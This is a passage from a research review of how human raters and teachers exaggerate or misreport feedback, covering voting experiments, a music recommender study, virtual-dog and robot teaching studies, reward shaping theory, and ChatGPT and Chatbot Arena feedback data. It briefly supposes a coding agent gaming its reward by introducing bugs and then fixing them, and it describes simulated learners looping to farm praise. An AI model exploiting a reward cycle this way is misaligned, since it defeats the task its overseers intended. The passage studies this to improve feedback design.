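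Puppe and Rollmann report that about 36% of proposals matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, and 49% matched it or came within 10%. In 18 of the 20 roles, the equilibrium was an all-or-nothing proposal, but they don't report how many proposals put everything on one project. Matches became more common as voters gained experience and when they knew everyone's ideals. However, the rounds with full information always came last, so practice may explain part of the increase in those rounds.

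People found the equilibrium most often when it meant backing their favourite project. In one set, all five voters wanted project 3 to get the most money, but their ideal amounts ranged from 55 to 70. If they all gave it 100, it would take the whole budget, which nobody wanted. In equilibrium, the two voters who wanted 55 put everything on one of the other projects. Only 11% of proposals in this set matched the equilibrium, though 28% were the best reply to what the others had done in the previous round. Raters who all want a cautious model, but disagree about how cautious, face a similar problem.

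The normalised median made people somewhat more honest. Under it, 19% of proposals matched the voter's ideal, compared with 6% under averaging when all roles are counted. In two of the four sets, one voter's ideal was the median on every project, and no voter could gain by lying if the others were honest. In the other two sets, one voter could gain, but only through a lie that was hard to find. In the set above, voter 1 could have got her ideal of 20, 20 and 60 by reporting 35, 35 and 30. The three medians would then have been 10, 10 and 30, which add up to 50, so the computer would have doubled them. This lie would have raised her pay from 32 cents to €2, but it meant asking for half as much as she wanted for project 3, and no participant in that role found it.

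Most of the dishonest reports under the median rule cost the voter nothing, because exaggerating often leaves a median unchanged. About 60% of all proposals were a best response to honest reports from everyone else, and most of these weren't honest. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others. Voters who could determine the result were more honest. When they knew everyone's ideals, 42% of their proposals were truthful, compared with 19% of other voters' proposals.

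The median also led to better results. Participants earned an average of 39 cents a round, compared with 33 under averaging, although the predicted equilibrium results were the same under both rules. An operator that switched to a median might therefore get a better model, but it still couldn't treat each report as the rater's true opinion.

The experiment probably overstates how readily a rater would misreport. The instructions asked participants to submit a vote and never asked for their honest opinion, so a student who put 100 on one project was following the rules as the researchers had described them. A rater who marks a mildly careless answer "dangerous" gives a false answer to a direct question, and some people will be more reluctant to do that.

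### Voting against a rival option

A voter who wants more of something only has to ask for more when votes are averaged, but under the Borda count, which resembles the way RLHF pools comparisons, she may have to rank a good rival option last. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested whether people do this. They recruited 144 people, almost all undergraduates, at the University of Bonn in 2006. Committees of three voted on four options, with each member giving 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the different options. The option with the most points won.

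The researchers set the payments so that the members had these rankings:

| Voter | Ranking | Information about the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | a > b > c > d | Their preferences, and in some sessions their votes |
| B | b > a > c > d | None |
| C | c > b > a > d | None |

If everyone votes honestly, b wins with 10 points, ahead of a with 9 and c with 8. If voter A instead moves b to the bottom of her ranking and gives d the 3 points b would have received, a wins with 9 points while b and c get 8 each. This earns her an extra €1.50.

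Kube and Puppe found that few people voted strategically when they couldn't see the others' votes. When voter A knew only the others' preferences, 4 of 36 people in that role cast a vote that would have won them a better result if the others had voted honestly, and 6 of 36 did so with a different set of payments. When voter A also saw the others' votes before casting her own, the rates rose to 50% and 52% of the cases in which she could gain. The increase was statistically clear with one set of payments (p = 0.015) and borderline with the other (p = 0.051).

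Voters who hadn't seen the others' votes had good reason to be careful about lying. Voter A's lie puts a ahead by only one point, so if voter B also votes dishonestly, c can win, which pays voter A €1.80 less than b. If honest voting were certain to get her b, the lie would be worth the risk only if it worked more than 55% of the time. About three-quarters of the uninformed voters were honest, so the chance that both of the others were honest was about 56%. This calculation is rough, because some dishonest votes would still have left a in the lead and honest voting carries risks too, but voter A's expected gain from lying was much less than €1.50.

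Many of these voters misreported in the opposite direction. In 47% of decisions made without seeing the votes, voter A gave the most points to b, her second choice. That put b three points ahead and protected her from a worse result. One participant explained, "I wanted to avoid receiving only my third- or fourth-highest alternative." Raters who did this would make the group look more united than it was, and an operator looking for extreme or unusual ratings would miss them.

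The researchers also varied whether a or b gave all three members equal pay, to see if concern for fairness was holding people back. This made no significant difference. About half of the people who saw the votes and could gain without risk still didn't take the money. Kube and Puppe suggest that some may have disliked reducing the others' earnings or preferred to be sincere.

Around a quarter of the uninformed voters also misreported, although they had no information to exploit. Kube and Puppe suspected that these voters were trying to block better-informed opponents, so in 2008 they ran a version with 96 new participants in which nobody had extra information and everyone knew it. Voters B and C were honest 73% of the time, close to the 75% in the original experiment. Kube and Puppe concluded that some participants find it hard to simply report what they want. If raters behave like this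 too, an operator that attributed every dishonest report to strategy would overestimate how common strategic feedback is.

Kube and Puppe treat the rate of about 50% as an upper limit for more complicated elections outside the laboratory, which seems too confident. Their participants played three rounds and learned the results only at the end, so they couldn't learn from experience as the voters in Karlsruhe did. They also had little money at stake and no personal interest in whether a or b won. A rater who believes that a model's medical advice will hurt people might try much harder to influence the result.

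### Clicks that shape recommendations

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues studied people with their own tastes in music. They built an online music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, then recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. They analysed the behaviour of 657 after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

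The researchers told a random subset of participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the others that it was learning what the general population liked. Before the second session, they also told a random third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest neither. The player actually chose every song in both sessions at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from some people hearing better-chosen music.

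Participants told that the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by those told that it tracked listening time. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and made about seven more clicks on the other controls.

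An earlier draft reported the difference between the two instructions as 1.9 times instead of 80%. The averages in the May 2024 version give a ratio of about 1.8.

An obvious objection is that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. A person who hears that the algorithm pays attention to likes may take this as a request to use the button. Cen and colleagues offer several replies:

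- People who heard about listening time rated three fewer songs than people who got no information, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons.
- Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so she had no easy way to guess that the researchers were comparing people who expected recommendations with people who didn't.
- The promise of recommendations increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned.
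- Younger and older people responded differently. The promise led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more among older participants, which would be odd if both groups were following the same hint.

These replies are more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the information about the algorithm. A participant who concentrates on how long she listens may forget about the like button. Cen and colleagues also cite changes in how much listening times varied from song to song, but those changes narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

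Cen and colleagues also expected the information to matter more to people who would get recommendations, since only they had something to gain from using it. They found no significant evidence of this. They suggest that participants already believed that likes were the best way to influence a recommender and used them more when they had a reason to. People with nothing to gain may also have behaved as they would on Spotify out of habit.

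The bigger difficulty is that the extra clicks may be honest. Someone who clicks "like" on 12 songs instead of 6 may enjoy all 12 and just be taking more trouble to say so. The researchers couldn't check, because they didn't know what each person thought of each song. So the experiment is good evidence that people adjust their feedback to how they expect it to be used, but much weaker evidence that they misreport their preferences.

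Some participants' comments fill this gap. After the sessions, the researchers asked whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. One participant, who had given a Blink-182 song a thumbs-up during the experiment to hear similar bands, wrote, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink." Others didn't like songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones. One YouTube user clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they enjoyed, so that the site wouldn't keep showing them the same things.

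Cen and colleagues report that about 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on real platforms, 28% described none and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are quite uncertain. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. In the earlier draft, the share was 60%. One of the examples of strategic behaviour in the question was giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar songs. People can do that with a song they like, so some of the 47% may never have misreported anything.

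### When people exaggerate

The three experiments measured different things:

| | Puppe and Rollmann | Kube and Puppe | Cen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants wanted | A division of money, set by the researchers | A winning option, set by the researchers | Music they liked |
| How reports became a result | Average or normalised median of five proposals | Points from three voters | An algorithm that participants knew little about |
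| When participants saw the result | After each round | At the end | After both sessions, if they expected recommendations |
| Main finding | 6% of proposals honest under averaging, 19% under the median | 11–17% manipulated when they knew others' preferences, 50–52% when they also saw the votes | 80% more likes and dislikes when told that the algorithm watched them rather than listening time |

People exaggerate more when the rule is simple. Many voters in Karlsruhe realised that they could pull an average towards their favourite project by allocating everything to it. Few worked out when to back a different project, and nobody found the lie that would have helped them under the normalised median. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found that people responding to a scoring algorithm also had more trouble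 with complex rules. Participants tended to underestimate the most important factor in the score and overestimate the least important, and these errors grew when the algorithm used more factors or weighted them less evenly.

People also exaggerate more when they can tell how a false report will affect the result. In the Bonn experiment, successful manipulation was more than three times as common when voters could see the other votes. In the Karlsruhe experiment, voters saw only the results, but many still learned from them to cast votes further from the outcome they preferred.

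Personal benefit matters too, though it doesn't have to be large. In the music experiment, the promise of recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7 more songs and occasional users, who presumably cared less about the recommendations, to rate 1.5 more. In the Karlsruhe experiment, honest proposals were rare in all four sets of ideals, even though exaggeration was worth only about a cent a round to some voters.

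### From the laboratory to paid raters

A contractor who rates chatbot answers usually doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. She doesn't know how the operator combines her ratings, she never sees how they change the model, and millions of people share the result.

Not knowing how feedback is combined should protect comparisons better than scores, since burying a rival answer takes more knowledge than inflating a score. Most people in Bonn didn't try to bury the rival option even when they knew the others' preferences. In Karlsruhe, most voters misreported under averaging in the first round with a new set of ideals, when they didn't know what anyone else wanted. They knew that the computer averaged the votes, but many raters would probably guess that a similar rule applied to them.

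Raters also have little chance to learn from the results. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the trained model's performance as an aggregate, delayed and noisy sign of how hard any one annotator worked. Similarly, if the next version of the model gives more warnings, a rater can't tell whether her 5s had anything to do with it. She may keep exaggerating or give up without good evidence of whether it worked. Someone who rates a personal assistant that adapts to her is much closer to the position of the music listeners.

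Raters benefit less personally from a model that everyone shares. In the music experiment, the closest match to paid raters is probably the group who were told that the system was learning the general population's tastes. They rated fewer songs than those who expected recommendations, but they had little reason to care what the system learned about other people. The painkiller rater does care, so she may exaggerate to help patients she will never meet.

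Other experiments suggest that people will give up money to influence an AI system. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the sums ranged from $1 to $6. Players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained anything, so habit probably explains part of the behaviour. The game also differs from rating answers, because a player who rejects an offer loses money, while a rater can exaggerate a score without losing anything.

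Unlike all these participants, paid raters also work for an operator who can check their work and stop hiring them. This should discourage obvious exaggeration, but raters with strong views may still exaggerate on debatable answers, where the operator can't easily prove them wrong.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured whether people rate language-model outputs strategically. The closest work is about careless ratings. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how a company can check preference annotators with a small set of test questions and a bonus for those who pass. Their theory implies that the test questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In their experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks. But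 the painkiller rater could pass all of these questions, because she exaggerates only about omissions that reasonable people might disagree about.

Researchers could test for strategic rating by adapting the music experiment. They could randomly assign raters to two groups and have both score the same chatbot answers, telling one group that the scores will train a model and the other that they are for a survey. Random assignment would spread the nurses and other sincere critics across both groups, so honest disagreement couldn't explain why the training group gave far more 5s, if it did. The training group might also read more carefully and notice more faults, so the researchers would need test questions to measure that. They could then tell some raters that nobody else was scoring the same answers. If those raters exaggerated just as much, they probably weren't doing it to outweigh other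 people.

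## Experiments on people who exaggerate in order to teach

Even a rater who trains a model alone, with no other raters to outweigh, may give a 5 to an output she thinks deserves a 2 because she expects the model to learn better from it. Psychologists and roboticists have studied this kind of teaching by having people train virtual dogs and small robots with praise and scolding. Most of the experiments date from 2015 to 2020. Their learners were far simpler than a language model, but the researchers knew exactly how each one responded to feedback, so they could tell whether a teacher's habits helped or hindered its learning.

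### Rating progress instead of the step

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge an action by itself or in light of what the learner usually does. Participants on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. They rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, where negative ratings stood for scolding or a mild electric shock, positive ratings for praise or treats, and 0 for doing nothing.

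Each participant got a dog that was already bad, alright or good at the task. For two rounds, bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings of the detour's first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
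|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if it was an improvement and scold the dog otherwise. Ratings of the bad dogs differed from those of the other two groups (p < 0.01), but the alright and good groups didn't differ reliably from each other.

The researchers had asked participants to train the dog, not to say how good the step was, so these ratings weren't dishonest. Participants may have praised the detour on purpose, to encourage a dog that kept crossing the green squares, or the detour may have really seemed better to them after two bad rounds. Only deliberate encouragement would be exaggerating to teach, and the experiment doesn't show which happened. The effect for an operator is the same either way, because the rating depends on the learner's history as well as on the action.

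### Three teaching strategies and one formula

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind can help a learner, and they describe three strategies that resemble the methods of animal trainers:

- **Diminishing returns:** the teacher gives less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it, which saves effort.
- **Differential feedback:** the teacher gives stronger ratings for bigger improvements or setbacks, which shows the learner what matters most.
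- **Policy shaping:** the teacher praises a mediocre action while it is still an improvement, then punishes it once the learner can do better. A policy is the learner's way of choosing actions.

All three follow from the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as usual, and V is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. A teacher who rates by advantage then gives these ratings:

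| Dog's usual route | Rating for crossing green | Rating for the detour | Rating for the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always crosses green | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Half crosses green, half takes the shortest route | −5 | +1 | +5 |
| Always takes the detour | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Always takes the shortest route | −10 | −4 | 0 |

An owner praises a bad dog for taking the detour but scolds a good dog for it, which is policy shaping. Owners praise the shortest route less as the dog masters it, and eventually not at all, which is diminishing returns. Within each row, bigger changes get stronger ratings.

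The formula fits the participants' ratings only roughly. It predicts a rating of about 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, but people gave those dogs the lowest ratings. Perhaps they expected a dog in training to have improved by the third round and scolded it when it hadn't.

### A learner that expects such feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues then designed an algorithm for teachers who rate by advantage, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each action, COACH adjusts the learner's parameters by

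α × rating × gradient of ln π(a | s)

where α is a step size and π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, scolding makes it less likely, and a 0 changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change can improve. A teacher can't see the learner's probabilities, so she has to estimate its usual behaviour by watching it.

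The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of them trained it by using a game controller to give ratings of +4, +1 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes.

The researchers compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats each rating as a sample of what the action is worth. Using TAMER, they taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with a burst of many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. One reward was much less than the earlier burst, so TAMER had lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

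Like TAMER, a reward model trained on numerical scores learns a fixed score for each answer. Suppose bad, mediocre and excellent answers are worth 0, 6 and 10, and raters score each answer by how much it improves on the chatbot's current ones. They would give a mediocre answer +6 while the chatbot still gives bad answers, and an excellent answer 0 once it always gives excellent ones. A reward model trained on both sets of scores would rate mediocre answers above excellent ones.

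Comparing two answers avoids this problem if the rater judges both against the same version of the chatbot, because the value of its usual behaviour then cancels out. Paid raters may also have little opportunity to grade progress, since they often judge isolated answers without knowing which version wrote them. Someone who has used and rated the same assistant for months has more opportunity to do so, much as a dog's owner does.

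### Praise as a message

A dog's owner may give it a biscuit because she expects it to repeat whatever earns biscuits, or because she wants to tell it that it did the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which of these reasons fits the feedback people give. The two reasons call for different feedback whenever the learner can walk in a loop.

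Suppose an owner wants her dog to follow a path to the house. She gives it +5 for returning to the path from the flowerbed and −1 for leaving the path. These ratings make clear what she wants, but a dog that tries to collect as many points as possible gains 4 each time it leaves and returns. If entering the house earns 10 points and ends the walk, the dog does better by trampling the flowers again and again. This is true even if it values a reward 10% less for every step it has to wait, because endless looping is then still worth about 18 points. The large reward for returning causes the problem. If she had given +1 instead of +5, the dog would have gained nothing by leaving and returning.

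Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues first had 39 people rate single steps by 24 virtual dogs in a garden of nine tiles. The ratings from 36 of the participants would have rewarded a dog for going round in a loop. When a loop mixed scolding with praise, the team used the participant's own answers about which mixtures a dog would prefer to nothing to judge whether the loop was rewarding overall.

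Most participants used one of two approaches, in roughly equal numbers. Some rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Others rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by pacing back and forth. Ho, Littman and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), found only one participant whose feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

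The loops might not matter if teachers phased out their praise once the dog had learned. To test this, the researchers had people train a single dog programmed to improve. Participants praised it less over time, but after two perfect days, a six-step loop still earned +0.67 on average, on a scale where a treat counts as 1. After seven perfect days, the loop earned +0.19, which wasn't reliably different from zero, though people were still praising the correct steps along the path.

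In the last three experiments, the learners responded to the feedback, so teachers could see the harm it did. Each of 540 people trained one of six learning algorithms, presented as a dog or, in one experiment, as a small child. Two of the algorithms treated ratings as evidence about what the teacher wanted, and the other four maximised reward. People generally taught all six to stay on the path, but they had much more success teaching the first two to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners often kept looping instead.

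Those learners could learn the task, because simulated teachers using a suitable set of rewards trained all six. But people whose learners exploited their praise didn't cut it back any faster than other participants, and in some conditions they gave more. They also tended to do worst with the algorithms that were best at maximising reward. If this holds for other learners, a teacher's exaggeration could do more harm as optimisation improves.

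People may exaggerate when they teach because it works on other people. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people treat punishment as a message to interpret, and expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one. A chatbot can interpret a written complaint during a conversation, but standard RLHF trains it to maximise the reward model's score, regardless of what raters meant by their ratings.

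People can create a reward cycle when they rate an AI agent step by step. For example, a coding agent that received +5 for fixing a bug and −1 for introducing one would gain 4 points each time it introduced a bug and then fixed it. A rater who scores one complete answer can't create a cycle, because the task ends with the answer.

### When extra rewards are harmless

Teachers can add rewards without creating such loops if they follow a rule that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The teacher gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from s to a new situation s′, she adds

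F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's discount factor, the weight it gives to a reward one step later. Such additions never change which behaviour is best. Multiplying all the original rewards by the same positive number is also safe. Any other change may make an inferior behaviour look best, unless the teacher knows more about the environment.

Potential works like height on a hill. Without discounting, a learner loses on the way down exactly what it gained on the way up, so the added rewards sum to zero around any loop (Brown University, 2024, lecture slides). If the dog's owner gives the path a potential of 5 and the flowerbed 0, the dog gains 5 by moving from the flowerbed to the path and loses 5 by moving back.

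With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is 4.5 for returning, −5 for leaving, and −0.5 for each step along the path. Leaving and returning then totals −0.95 after discounting, the same as two steps along the path, so the dog has no reason to prefer the flowerbed.

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, goes through the proof. The added rewards change the value Q(s, a) of every action available in a situation by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen also describes a failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

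The theorem allows the painkiller rater little safe exaggeration. All answers to a question start from the same situation and lead to the same end, so a potential could only shift all their scores equally. The rater could mark every answer to the question three points worse without changing which is best, but doing so only for the mildly careless answer might change it.

She could also double all her scores without changing which answer is best. But with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, this has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β, so the trained model would give its top-scoring answers more often than the operator intended.

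### What teachers assume about the learner

People exaggerate to teach when they expect the learner to respond to exaggeration in a particular way. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied these expectations by looking at which learners people teach best. They recruited 791 people to teach virtual dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. Each dog started on the tile next to its door, so the teacher first had to teach it to walk away from home, then to walk back. Each participant trained three dogs, with 40 steps per dog.

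Most of the dogs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (rating + γ × best estimate for the next tile)

The researchers set α to 0.9, so each new rating largely replaced the old estimate. They varied γ, which determines how much weight the dog gives future rewards. They also tested two kinds of dog that ignored future rewards and kept a total or an average of the ratings for each action.

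| Learner | Share of dogs that people taught successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Keeps a total of ratings | 30–33% |
| Keeps an average of ratings | 26–27% |

Chuang and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher who knew the update rules could teach all these dogs equally fast, so the differences in the table reflect how people teach. They estimate that such a teacher would need 11 steps on average. People did best with a dog that responded strongly to the latest rating and didn't plan ahead, but even when they succeeded with it, they took about 21 or 22 steps.

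The poor results with dogs that kept totals or averages seem to conflict with those of Ho and colleagues, whose participants did best with learners that treated ratings as signals about each action. The need to reverse a lesson, which the garden task didn't involve, probably explains much of the difference. After three scoldings for going home, a dog that keeps a total needs three equal rewards just to get back to zero, while a Q-learning dog with γ at 0 moves from −1 to +0.8 after one full reward.

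The experiment also provides some evidence on whether explaining the training process would discourage exaggeration. All participants could see the dog's current preferences, and about half could also preview how each possible rating would change them. The preview didn't significantly raise the success rate (p = 0.42), though successful teachers who had it needed slightly fewer steps. Telling raters that the model will treat a 2 as a 2 is simpler than showing them a preview, but these results suggest that people may keep their teaching habits even when they can see clearly how the learner responds.

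### Should a learner take people literally?

An operator who suspects that raters exaggerate to teach could try to correct for it, perhaps by treating some 5s as 2s. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a similar choice for robots that learn what people want by watching them. A literal person pursues her own goal, while a pedagogic person acts to show the robot what the goal is. The robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

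In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's fine. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal concludes that there is a two-thirds chance that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain of it, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If grass is allowed and the person just happened to choose the pavement, the second robot is more wrong than the first.

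Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this when the person and the robot share a payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic:

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

Each inequality follows from how they define the four types:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't help.
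2. The pedagogic person chooses her behaviour to do at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.
3. The literal robot is the best possible response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help.

A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore never does worse than one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. A robot that correctly recognises a teacher can do better than either.

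Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data from 60 people who had walked through grids of coloured tiles, some of which took points away. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and they earned money for that person's points too. The robots had to infer which colours were dangerous.

As predicted, the literal robot did better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot did with people who weren't. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem was how real people differed from the model.

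One difference was that not everybody in the teaching group taught. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture therefore explained only part of the gap.

Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show why with an invented dataset of nine observations, in which each person has one of two goals. One model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but is worse at working out people's goals from it. Likewise, an operator could predict raters' marks very accurately and still misjudge what the raters think of the answers.

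The proof makes two assumptions that may fail for raters. It assumes a shared payoff, which rules out influence exaggeration, where raters want different models. Its second inequality also assumes that a person's teaching helps a literal learner. This was not the case for the participants of Ho and colleagues, whose praise led reward-maximising dogs to go round in circles. The human data consist of routes through a grid, so they don't directly show how an operator should interpret numerical ratings.

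Other researchers have had more success with learners that interpret people less literally. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) modelled a speaker who either tells a learner which mushroom to pick or describes which kinds are good. Their learner infers both what the speaker values and how far ahead she is planning, which reduces the risk of relying on a wrong model of her.

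In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player taught the other by typing messages. Teachers tended to start by describing what they valued, then switch to simple praise or criticism as the learner improved. When the researchers replaced the human learners with artificial ones, a learner that made extra assumptions about what teachers meant came close to human performance and did better than a more literal one. But these learners could use the written messages to work out which features the teacher cared about, which isn't possible with a rating of 5 and no comment.

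### When exaggeration helps and when it misleads

Exaggeration can speed up a slow learner if the teacher watches it closely. Suppose a model's caution is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the rater wants a 6, and each rating moves the model a tenth of the way towards the number she reports. If she honestly reports 6, the model needs 22 ratings to get within 0.4 of her goal. If she reports 10, the model passes 6 on the seventh. She then has to switch to honest ratings. If she keeps reporting 10, the model reaches 9.7 by the thirtieth rating.

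The trainers of dogs and robots could make that switch because they saw the next action within seconds. A chatbot rater usually can't, because the operator collects a large batch of ratings before training the next version. If she is the only rater and scores every answer of this kind 5, an accurate reward model will predict a 5, so she has set the final target too high instead of speeding up progress towards the right one.

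The penalty for drifting from the starting model gives her a better reason to exaggerate, because it limits how much the model changes even when the reward model predicts her ratings perfectly. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the careless answer almost disappeared only when she exaggerated. If that is what she wants, exaggeration gets her closer to it. But the penalty also limits the damage from errors in the reward model. If the reward model has learned to mark down every answer that states a dose, her exaggeration will also make the model withhold doses more often.

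## Records from working systems, and the limits of detection

Laboratory researchers can count exaggerated reports because they choose what participants want or program the learner. An operator with a working system has only the ratings. The operator may be able to tell that raters want to influence the model, or that they have become harsher, but it is much harder to tell whether a rating differs from what the rater thinks.

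### Why ChatGPT users give feedback

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports on a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, found through social media, user forums and Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Of these users, 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, 63% had said whether a regenerated answer was better, and 29% had typed comments. According to the paper, OpenAI used reports of false answers from these features, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts.

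The survey asked the 152 people who had typed comments why they had written their most recent one. "Contribute to AI development" ranked first among the main reasons, ahead of commenting on a particular use, reporting a bug and suggesting a feature. Social and ethical concerns ranked last among the listed reasons.

Many of these users evidently cared how the model turned out. But people can contribute to AI development by reporting honestly, and these answers don't show whether anyone clicked thumbs down on a response they thought was fine. Cooper and Zafiroglu couldn't check because they had no access to the feedback itself. They also learned the motives only of people who had typed comments. Those people could explain what they wanted changed, so they had less need to exaggerate a rating than someone who only clicked a thumb.

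Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also make exaggeration hard to define. A user who finds the painkiller answer mildly careless can click thumbs up, thumbs down or do nothing. Thumbs down may be the closest option to her real opinion, even though someone who thinks the answer is dangerous would click the same button.

Users rarely learn what their feedback achieved. Only 11% of those who had typed comments said they had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and 47% neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed their reason for commenting. Not knowing could lead some people to rate more harshly next time and others to stop giving feedback. The respondents were mostly young early adopters, and Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that they don't represent ChatGPT users in general.

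### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Voting records show how people actually judged answers, which the survey couldn't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models. They vote for one answer, call a tie or say both are bad, and learn the models' names only afterwards. The study used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

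For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for each, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

People who wanted to push AI companies to do better could produce this pattern by rejecting answers they considered acceptable. Chen and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that people got used to better models and raised their standards. They tested several alternatives:

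- **Harder questions:** the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts.
- **Changes to the website:** the share also rose within the periods between changes to the voting page.
- **Different voters:** the same voters, identified by network address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also arrived harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they first voted.
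- **Poorer judgment:** among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat.

Some of these results fit poorly with certain kinds of strategic voting. Voters who didn't know which models they were judging couldn't easily punish a particular company, and newcomers were harsher before they could have learned from earlier votes on the site. But a voter who rejected more pairs because she wanted every model to improve would leave the same record as one who had higher standards. Both would still pick the better answer whenever they picked one.

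Chen and colleagues' own model shows why votes alone can't settle this. A voter says "both are bad" if

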